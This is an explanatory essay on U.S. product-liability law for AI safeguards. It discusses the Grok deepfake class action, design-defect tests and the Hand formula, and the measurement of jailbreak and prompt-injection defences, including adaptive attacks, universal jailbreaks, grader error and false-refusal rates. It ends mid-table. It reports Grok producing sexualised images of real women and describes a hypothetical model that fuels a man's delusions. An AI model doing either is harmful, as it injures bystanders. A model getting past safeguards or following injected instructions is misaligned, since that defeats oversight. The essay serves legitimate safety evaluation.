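# Which AI Safety Methods Are Mature Enough That Leaving Them Out Is Unreasonable

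## What the law means by a feasible safer design

Product liability is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that decides when a company must pay for injuries its products cause. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. Some cases concern a single defective unit, such as a bottle with cracked glass. Harder cases concern a product that was made as planned, but the injured person says its design was too dangerous. Courts usually compare such a product with a feasible safer design, meaning a version that would have reduced the harm and that the maker could have built at the time at acceptable cost. Injured people have now begun to bring design claims against the makers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. Judges and juries in these cases have to consider which safety methods work well enough, at low enough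 cost, that a developer had no good reason to leave them out.

In January 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in federal court in California against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over its chatbot Grok. She alleges that Grok undressed women and girls in photographs and posted the results publicly on the social network X. Part of her case is a comparison with competitors. Google and OpenAI use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive content out of their training data, she alleges, and xAI does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. She also faults the company's red-teaming, meaning organised attempts by testers to defeat a safeguard. With industry-standard safeguards in place the images would never have existed, she says, as Tech Policy Press recounts in *Breaking Down a Class Action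 Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. One complaint over Grok, which the ABA Journal describes, puts the output at more than 4.4 million images in nine days, with somewhere between 41% and 65% of them sexualised. In a related class action, which Michigan Public (2026) covered in July, the plaintiffs want better guardrails as well as money. (xAI took the name SpaceXAI that month.)

If Doe proves everything she says about Google and OpenAI, she will have shown that filtering is technically possible and that two very large companies could afford it. That would still leave open whether filtering would have prevented her injury, since a model trained without pornography may still have learned from beach photographs what a person in a bikini looks like. It would also leave open how much filtering would have reduced the quality of xAI's model. Who has to prove these things, and what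 happens if nobody can, depends on which state's law applies, which legal theory she pleads, and whether Grok is legally a product.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through an automated process of trial and error that adjusts the weights until the predictions improve. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that developers therefore discover the weights rather than design them. When a model misbehaves, no engineer designed the part responsible. This fits poorly with law that developed around products like machines and fuel tanks, but developers still make many choices.

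Developers first choose what goes into the training data. They can remove abusive images or detailed instructions for making weapons, for example, so that the model never learns from them. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. In refusal training, developers use examples or rewards to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In constitutional training, they write a set of principles, and the model itself uses them to judge and revise answers.

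Other methods work on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes to produce each word. A circuit breaker is a training method that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful output, so that the model cannot complete that output. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states while the model is answering, without changing the model.

Output monitoring is a separate check on what the model receives or writes, which can block an exchange, reroute it or report it. One variety is the constitutional classifier, a monitor that developers train on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Unlike constitutional training, which changes the model itself, the classifier is separate from the model. Developers add such checks largely because of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

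The service around the model includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), identity checks, help for users in distress, and staff who review suspicious accounts. A company that releases a model's weights for download lets anyone run and alter the model on their own computers, so it gives up nearly all of this service and any monitor it runs there. Only what the company trained into the weights goes out with them, and the recipient may be able to train that away.

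The layers matter legally because the plaintiff chooses which alternative design to propose. A developer can attach an output monitor to a finished model, but has to retrain the model from scratch to filter its original training data. A well-advised plaintiff will usually propose the monitor, which costs less, either alone or together with data filtering.

### The tests for a defective design

The best-known test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Restatements don't bind courts, but courts often adopt them. Under section 2(b), a product's design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and when leaving that alternative out makes the product not reasonably safe. The second condition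 matters because a safer version nearly always exists. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous advice. Courts decide whether the omission was unreasonable with a risk-utility test, which compares the risks of the design with its benefits and with the cost and drawbacks of the alternative. A comment to the section leaves room for plaintiffs to succeed without offering an alternative in the narrow case where the product is so dangerous and has so little social use that nobody should sell it.

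Lawyers disagree about how widely courts have adopted section 2(b). Catherine Sharkey writes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for design, but few have adopted the strict version, which requires the plaintiff to point to an alternative to win. The Restatement's drafters, however, have long read the case law as close to a consensus in their favor. Some of this disagreement is about labels, since a judge can treat a workable alternative as central to the plaintiff's case without calling it a formal requirement.

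Many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California, which has its own rule. It comes from the state Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), a case about a high-lift loader. Ray Barker was raising a load of lumber on sloping ground when his co-workers saw it begin to tip and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. His expert said the loader should have had outriggers, mechanical arms that extend to the ground to steady the machine. The defence expert answered that no competing loader of similar height had them, but conceded that one competitor offered them as an option on a model that could lift to 40 feet rather than 32. Barker's expert also called seat belts essential, while the defence said they would trap an operator who needed to get out fast. Many arguments about AI safeguards are similar to the ones in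 that trial, such as that a rival already offers the safeguard, that it suits a different kind of product, or that it would make things worse.

The jury found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two. The Supreme Court of California reversed because of a faulty jury instruction, and set out two ways of proving a design defect. The first is to show that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, words this consumer-expectation test for judges to read to juries, and includes foreseeable misuse. Because consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, the court also allowed a second way, in which the plaintiff proves only that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then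 prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

CACI No. 1204 is the instruction for that second route, and Ramakrishnan reproduces the 2026 text. The jury weighs five listed factors:

- how grave the potential harm was
- how likely it was to occur
- whether a safer alternative design was feasible when the defendant made the product
- what the alternative would have cost
- what disadvantages it would have had

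The judge can add other considerations that bear on the case, so feasibility is only one of those weighed. The plaintiff does not have to build a safer machine, because it is the manufacturer that has to show that the considerations, on balance, favor its design.

The judges in *Barker* moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer because the feasibility and cost of alternatives are technical matters that the injured person generally knows little about. They held that the manufacturer must persuade the jury, not merely produce some evidence. They also let the jury judge with hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. The reason for moving the burden also applies to AI, because a developer can measure how often a monitor catches dangerous requests and blocks harmless ones, while outsiders mostly cannot, at least not on real traffic.

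By contrast, section 82.005 of the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* requires the claimant to prove, as more likely than not, that a "safer alternative design" existed and that the defect was a producing cause of the injury. The claim fails unless the alternative meets every part of the definition. It must be a design that would, in reasonable probability, have "prevented or significantly reduced" the risk of the claimant's injury "without substantially impairing the product's utility". It must also have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the control of the manufacturer or seller, using scientific knowledge that was "existing or reasonably achievable". The chapter also covers negligence suits over defective products, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the requirement by suing for negligence instead.

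For language models, this wording is more favorable to plaintiffs than it first looks. The safer design need only have "significantly reduced" the risk, so it can qualify even if it sometimes fails. A refusal that an expert can jailbreak in an afternoon may still stop most ordinary users, and the expert's success doesn't matter if an ordinary user caused the harm. "Reasonably achievable" extends beyond what companies were already selling towards the state of the art, the best knowledge and technique available at the time. The phrase about leaving the seller's control is harder to apply. Downloadable weights leave on a definite day, but a hosted chatbot never really leaves, because the developer keeps running and changing it.

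Texas law also gives manufacturers a rebuttable presumption in their favour if the design met mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk. This presumption does little for AI developers while advance regulation of their models remains, in Ramakrishnan's word, "anemic".

Who has the burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose nobody has measured whether filtering image data would have stopped Grok from producing pictures like Doe's. In Texas, Doe would lose because she has to prove that filtering would have worked. Under California's risk-benefit test, she would still have to show that Grok's design was a substantial factor in her harm, but after that the missing evidence would count against xAI.

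States still differ on what a plaintiff must prove. In July 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court held in *Maywald v. Toyota* that a plaintiff must prove first that the product was defective and then, separately, that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous (described by the law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani in *Arizona Supreme Court Reaffirms Two-Part Framework for Strict Product Liability*). California's judges rejected that two-part requirement in 1972 because it placed too heavy a burden on injured people.

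### Negligence and the Hand formula

A plaintiff can also sue in negligence, where the jury judges the company's conduct rather than its product. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), she must prove that the defendant was negligent in designing the product (or in making, inspecting or supplying it) and that this negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Under a companion instruction, *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), jurors decide whether the defendant used reasonable care by balancing what it knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of the safety measures. According to the notes for judges, "knew or should have known" includes the duty to inspect or test, so a company can't use its failure to look for a risk as an excuse for not knowing about it.

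Judge Learned Hand gave this balance its algebraic form in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent when

B < P × L

Written like that, the formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. AI safeguards do not, so the useful version compares the burden with the reduction in expected loss. If P₀ is the probability without the safeguard and P₁ the probability with it, the omission is negligent when

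B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

The difference between the simple and corrected formulas can decide a case. In a hypothetical case, a developer faces a 2% chance each year of a $300 million harm, and an output monitor would reduce that chance to 0.5%. The simple formula compares the monitor's cost with the full expected loss of $6 million a year, so a monitor costing $5 million a year looks obligatory. The corrected formula counts only the loss the monitor would prevent, which is 1.5% of $300 million, or $4.5 million a year. Under that formula, the developer may reasonably leave out the monitor if it costs $5 million a year, but not if it costs $3 million.

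B must include both the computing bill and what users lose when the safeguard blocks harmless requests, a loss that corresponds to the "disadvantages" in CACI 1204. P is the probability a careful developer would have estimated beforehand, without the hindsight that *Barker* allows.

Competitors' practices matter a good deal here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-related industry standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Doe's point about Google and OpenAI probably helps her most in this part of her case. If two rivals take a precaution year after year, a jury will find it hard to believe that the burden was too great. The inference is weaker when the defendant is a small company, or when the rival's product does something different, as the taller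 loader did in *Barker*.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed attempt in Congress to write these rules for AI is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. A year later, several senators were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for AI makers, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Its wording is still worth studying because it shows the result of adapting section 2(b) to machine learning.

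The bill treats every AI system as a product. A claimant who alleges a defective design must prove that, at the time of sale or distribution, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the system not reasonably safe. This test is nearly word for word from the Restatement. The claimant need not prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define that phrase, which could be as narrow as the Restatement's comment on nearly worthless products or much broader.

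Their definition of "design" is the new part. It covers the selection of training data, "training, testing, auditing, and fine-tuning", and even "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the behaviour in question. A plaintiff in Doe's position could propose a filtered data set, or a proper round of testing, as her alternative design.

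Other provisions would also help claimants. A system that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would count as defective with respect to the risks that rule addresses, while compliance would only be a factor the court may consider. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive liability. Recoverable harm would include financial and reputational injury and mental anguish, which matters a great deal for victims of fake images. The act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

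The senators' bill applies the alternative-design requirement to claims that the developer failed to take reasonable care over design. A separate provision makes developers strictly liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", however careful they were, and the text does not apply the requirement there. This difference could prove important, because a claimant without an alternative design might sue under strict liability instead. Courts would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow that.

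| Rule | The plaintiff must prove | The defendant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement (Third) § 2(b) | A reasonable alternative design; product not reasonably safe without it; causation | Nothing on design |
| California, consumer expectations | Product less safe than ordinary consumers expect; causation | Nothing on design |
| California, risk-benefit (CACI 1204) | The design was a substantial factor in the harm | Benefits of the design outweigh its risks |
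| Texas § 82.005 | A safer alternative design, feasible at the time; causation | Nothing on design |
| Negligence (California) | Lack of reasonable care; causation | Nothing on care |
| AI LEAD Act (bill), design claim | Lack of reasonable care; a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable; causation | Nothing on design |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Except for negligence, these state-law rules apply only if a product caused the harm. Courts traditionally limited product liability to physical goods and left services to negligence law, and software fits neither category well. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object.

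The leading decision on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), went the other way. A mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbot. The federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss her product-liability claims and held that the chatbot was a product, but only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. That distinction will be hard to apply in practice. An output monitor is part of the app, but the plaintiff's complaint about its absence is that certain words reached the user.

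*Garcia* was also a ruling by a single trial judge at an early stage, and it binds no other court. Ramakrishnan regards the question as unsettled and cites conflicting decisions on other software. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft app is a product. In 2023, a federal judge in California let product claims proceed against particular features of social media platforms, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products and allowed only negligence claims. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that ChatGPT cannot be a product, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill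 Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

Sharkey thinks courts should stop asking whether something is tangible when they decide whether it is a product. Judges extended product liability to cars and then to mass-produced goods because those technologies exposed people to danger on a new scale, and she would class AI as a product for the same reason.

### Products and procedures

Ramakrishnan accepts that this may be a defensible choice. But he worries that product law directs jurors' attention to the finished product, when the fault in an AI case often lies in what people did around it.

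Testing is his clearest example. Suppose a developer's system prompt is faultless, but the company tested too little and released a model with a hidden tendency to do harm. Jurors who receive CACI 1204 must then consider the cost and disadvantages of an alternative design. But there is no obvious alternative to consider, because the developer did not know about the tendency and so could not design around it. The real issue is how much testing was reasonable, which jurors decide directly under the negligence instruction.

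In a negligence case, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has stressed, a plaintiff who proves that the company skipped a test must also prove that the test would have prevented the harm by leading the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard. That can be hard to show when systems are this opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation once negligence is clear. He cites Judge Guido Calabresi's ruling in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which lets a jury infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident.

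Monitoring by staff raises a different problem, because it can fail even when nothing in the model needed a different design. For example, an employee might miss an account that software flagged as suspicious, and the user might then carry out a cyberattack. How much human review is reasonable also depends on how good the flagging software is, but a design-defect claim treats the two separately. If the monitor is a separate model that watches all of the company's systems and never interacts with them, it may not be part of any product the company sold. Liability could then depend on details of network architecture that have nothing to do with fault.

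Product liability law does not apply when nothing is sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that keeps a model in-house and uses it as a sales agent on message boards, where it encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother. The brother who was attacked has a negligence claim against the company but no product liability claim. The same goes for people harmed by a thief who steals a company's badly guarded model weights.

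His remaining objection applies directly to Grok. Product law developed to protect consumers, and courts still tend to assess risk from the consumer's point of view. In 1998 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product a third party had turned into a weapon, partly because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The women in Grok's pictures are in the same position as the victims of that weapon, because a user who asks for a fake nude and gets one has had his expectations met. On these facts the consumer-expectation test looks like a poor choice for Doe, and the risk-benefit test looks much better, so long as the court counts harm to bystanders among the risks.

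In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey had already answered an earlier form of the procedural objection, raised by the law professor Bryan Choi. She argues that product law does not stop courts from considering human processes. Manufacturing defects often come from human error on the production line, and a plaintiff can cite a developer's choices about cleaning data or testing models to support a product claim. She sees the focus on the product as an advantage because a company's internal practices are often hard for outsiders to see. She also thinks a manufacturer's duties continue after release, so a developer cannot red-team a model once, file the paperwork and ignore what users later do with it. When users share the blame, she would have courts ask who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, so they would not have to trace each output to its cause inside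 the model.

Ramakrishnan grants that such evidence is admissible but doubts that jurors will give it the right weight once the instruction has told them to think about a design. Sharkey's position seems stronger for safeguards that a developer builds into the system, which include most of the methods described above. A jury can compare a model with an output monitor to one without, just as it can compare loaders with and without outriggers, and evidence about testing helps show what the developer could have known. Her reply doesn't resolve his examples of staff review and internal use, because the product in those cases may have no defect or may never have been on sale.

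Plaintiffs can often plead negligence alongside a product claim, which covers only part of the gap. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court refused to let a jury find that the company had negligently designed a vehicle whose design was not defective, so an unclear answer on whether a design was defective can also defeat the negligence claim. Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act would help with testing, which it includes in its definition of "design". It would do less for a victim of careless account reviewers, whom the definition does not mention. A model that was never released outside the company also has no date of sale or distribution, which is when the bill would have a court look for the safer alternative.

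## How to test whether a safety method works and what it costs

When a plaintiff says an output monitor would have prevented her injury and the developer says it would not, they disagree about something a tester can measure. The tester first names the harm and the likely attacker, then compares the same model with and without the safeguard to measure how much harm the safeguard prevents and what drawbacks it has. Outsiders then repeat the test, and the developer checks whether the results hold up with real users.

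### The harm, the attacker and the comparison

A test has to specify the harm, because a model's safeguards can be much stronger against one kind of misuse than another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. Breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer's evidence about weapons is therefore of little use in a case like Doe's.

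A test needs to define the attacker just as carefully. Someone who simply asks for a fake nude differs from a chemist who spends a week trying to get past the safeguards. Most attackers see only the model's answers, while someone who has downloaded the weights can inspect and alter the model itself. With AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sorting email, the attacker may not be the user. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent follows them instead of the user's.

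A fair test compares the same model with and without the safeguard, on the same requests and at the same settings. Those settings include reasoning time, because longer reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) notes. Even careful developers don't always manage a clean comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Anthropic's monitors, but the older one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4. The paper argues that this hardly matters because resistance depends mainly on the monitor. That may be right, but an opposing lawyer would certainly question it.

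### How much the safeguard prevents

The usual measure of effect is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output. If 400 of 1,000 attempts succeed against the unguarded model and 40 of 1,000 succeed against the guarded one, the rate has fallen from 40% to 4%. That is a drop of 36 percentage points, or 90%. Both figures matter, because a fall from 1% to 0.1% is also a 90% drop but only 0.9 percentage points. Neither figure can be used directly in the Hand formula, which requires the probability of injury. That probability also depends on how many people try an attack and what they do with the output.

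When a test produces thousands of answers, another language model usually decides which ones count as harmful. Timm and colleagues, who produced their leaderboard for the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, checked their automatic grader against human judgments of 600 answers. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those rates, an attack that worked every time would be recorded as succeeding about 76% of the time.

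The grader's misses matter because the FAR.AI team was looking for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain, and set the threshold at 75%. In biology the grader missed 33% of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would have scored only about 67% if the misses were spread evenly. They were evidently uneven, because the test found ten universal biology jailbreaks in an older version of Grok. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

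An answer that gets past the safeguard can also still be useless. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 during a test of difficult science questions, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. In their tests of monitors, they count an answer as harmful only if it scores at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappears as models improve, so a developer can't rely on it for protection.

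### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a defence

Researchers often take their attacks from a public benchmark. HarmBench, for example, is a standard set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, and AgentDojo is a set of simulated office and banking tasks with prompt injections planted in them. These benchmarks make results easy to reproduce. But their attacks are older than the defence being tested, so its makers may have trained on them or on similar ones, and a real attacker will try something else when an old attack fails.

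*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attackers revised their attempts based on how the defence responded, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

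| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on earlier attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Two of the prompt-based defences had let through as few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks. For one of the three trained defences, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The trained defences included circuit breakers, which are covered below. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded on every scenario. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool an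 automatic grader instead of the defence.

They set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, and when testing filters they let the attacker see a confidence score that a real service might hide. They tested each defence on the benchmark its makers had used, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers, which would help a plaintiff in Texas, because the alternative design a plaintiff proposes there need not stop every attacker.

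Work in 2026 has mostly confirmed the pattern, though with smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on another the gap was 11.5 points. The attackers and models differ from those in the 2025 study, so the size of the gap does not depend only on the defences. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also restored much of the success that fixed attacks had lost, and it describes low attack success rates against a fixed list as easy to achieve.

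Testing a defence only with attacks written by one model can also make it look stronger than it is. In November, *MetaPI* (2026) reported that none of the defences it tested kept both strong security and strong usefulness under adaptive attack. But when the researchers used a GPT model to write the attacks, the success rate was only 29%, because the model often refused to write them.

Some newer defences use fixed rules outside the model to limit what an agent may do, whatever text it reads. An attacker's text can fool a filter but can't change these rules, so these defences may stay effective for longer. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that nobody has yet run a standard, independent set of adaptive tests on them, and that most of the evidence for their security still comes from fixed lists of attacks.

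### What a perfect score proves

Occasionally a defence withstands every attack tried against it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to stop a model from leaking secrets, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, held up, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

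To see how much that proves, suppose each attack has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 attacks without a failure the true rate could still be about 10%, after 300 about 1%, and after 3,000 about 0.1%.

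For 15,000 attacks the bound is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. An attacker can easily make 5,000 attempts with a script, and at that success rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The bound also assumes independence, and a tester's attacks are usually variations on a few ideas. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If the n attacks fall into families of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a family are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then

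effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 15,000 attacks came from 100 families of 150, with ρ at 0.5. The effective number of attacks would be about 199, and the upper bound would rise from 0.02% to 1.5%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a perfect score, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to judge how varied the attacks were, and an opposing expert can reasonably disagree.

A harder problem is that testers' attempts are not a sample of what real attackers do. In the FAR.AI test, none of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's flagship. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all such combinations could still be. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist despite the perfect score. Attackers also share what works, so one success posted on a public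 forum can matter more than thousands of failures. But most users never try to jailbreak anything, so a test full of expert attacks will exaggerate the danger they pose.

Persistence matters in the same way when the rate isn't zero. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the testing company Gray Swan, lists, for 54 models, the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 44% chance of getting help at least once from Neon and a 13% chance from Astra.

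### What the safeguard costs

*SoK* (2026), a review of work on jailbreaks, found that 20 of the 28 studies it compared judged attacks by their success rate alone. But a jury using CACI 1204 also weighs a safety method's cost and disadvantages, so tests need to measure those separately.

A false refusal happens when the system declines or blocks a harmless request. Developers can estimate how often this happens by testing on a collection of ordinary conversations, such as the public WildChat set, or on their own traffic. The first constitutional classifiers from Anthropic refused 0.38% of the company's live traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05%. Some of those refusals will have been correct, so the false refusal rates are a little lower.

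A low rate of wrongful blocks is misleading because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will block about 5,000 harmless exchanges, or fifty for every dangerous one. Wrongful blocks also affect some users more than others. If most are in conversations with biology students and nurses, the product may be close to useless for them even though the average rate looks excellent.

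Compute overhead is the extra computation a safeguard needs, as a percentage of the computation used to run the model without it. There is no standard benchmark for it, and developers measure it on whatever mix of requests they expect. Anthropic's first classifiers added 23%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their latest system needs 40 times less computation than an intermediate version, which needed about 50% more than the first classifiers. If 23% is the right starting point, the new overhead is a little under 1%. The percentage leaves out the cost of building the monitor and paying people to maintain it, which a small developer must spread over far fewer customers.

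The capability penalty is the loss in useful performance that a safety method causes. Researchers usually measure it with exams in subjects such as science and coding for chatbots, and by the share of tasks completed for agents. *AutoDojo* found that one defence, DRIFT, kept the success rate of fixed attacks below 10%, but cut the share of tasks completed by an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%, a drop of more than a third. A defendant in Texas would cite that drop as a substantial loss of utility. A chatbot's score on a general exam, however, may not fall even when a safeguard has removed knowledge that only a few specialists need.

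### What outsiders have found

A developer that tests its own safeguard chooses the attacks, the grader and when to stop. An outside test takes those choices away from the developer, but it usually examines a whole product rather than a single method. Nasr and colleagues want companies to tell their testers how the defences work, because a determined attacker may find out anyway.

In July 2026 the FAR.AI team ran the same attacks against flagship models from four companies. They used the 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled. After screening them all in three rounds, they tested the remaining attacks on 72 harmful requests in each domain, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable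 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's attacks produced 385 for Grok, 231 for Gemini, and none for the other two. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the other two, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at more than $14,000, if one exists.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to their target because they cost too much to run at this scale, so Claude and GPT have passed the easier kind of test. The failures are more informative, because the minimum standard is built around defences that other developers have described publicly and already run in production. A plaintiff could use a failure as very strong evidence that meeting the standard was feasible. She would still need to show which defence would have helped her, since the test compares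 complete systems and can't separate the effect of the monitor from that of the training behind it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a system's resistance by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) shows that this time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. However, the comparison covers only two systems and concerns biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

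Progress elsewhere was uneven. Davies said AISI's testers needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and about five hours for others. He found that general capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he credited the gains to companies' investment in safeguards. Developers therefore can't easily argue that better protection has to wait for more capable models.

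AISI's list of publications up to late November 2026 includes no second trends report, so these remain its latest figures of this kind. They may also be getting harder to interpret, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert labour are no longer a good measure of how difficult an attack is once a machine can do the searching.

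### Performance in real use

Live traffic is the best place to measure false refusals and running costs. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% refusal rate by shadow deployment, in which the monitor reads real exchanges and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. This costs little, is safe, and tests the system on the odd and misspelled messages people actually write.

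It is much worse at finding what the monitor misses, since nobody reviews an exchange that raised no alarm. Staff can read a random sample of unflagged exchanges, but if they read 3,000 and find nothing dangerous, then by the rule of three up to 0.1% could still be dangerous, or 10,000 a day on a service with 10 million daily exchanges. Developers therefore also need evidence such as complaints, investigations of banned accounts, and continued red-teaming of the deployed system. If outsiders can see the harm, as they could with Grok's pictures, developers can also count cases before and after adding the safeguard.

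### A scale of maturity

NASA uses technology readiness levels to rate how mature a technology is, from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked on real missions. A court could use a simpler four-step scale for AI safeguards.

| Step | What it proves | What stays open | Nearest readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A single laboratory result | The method can work under its inventors' conditions | Whether the result depends on their model, attacks or grader | 3–4 |
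| 2. Outside replication | The effect is real and other people can produce it | Whether it survives an attacker who studies it | 4–5 |
| 3. Survival of adaptive attacks | Skilled people tried to break it and failed, within a stated budget | Whether it is affordable, and whether a better attack will appear | 5–6 |
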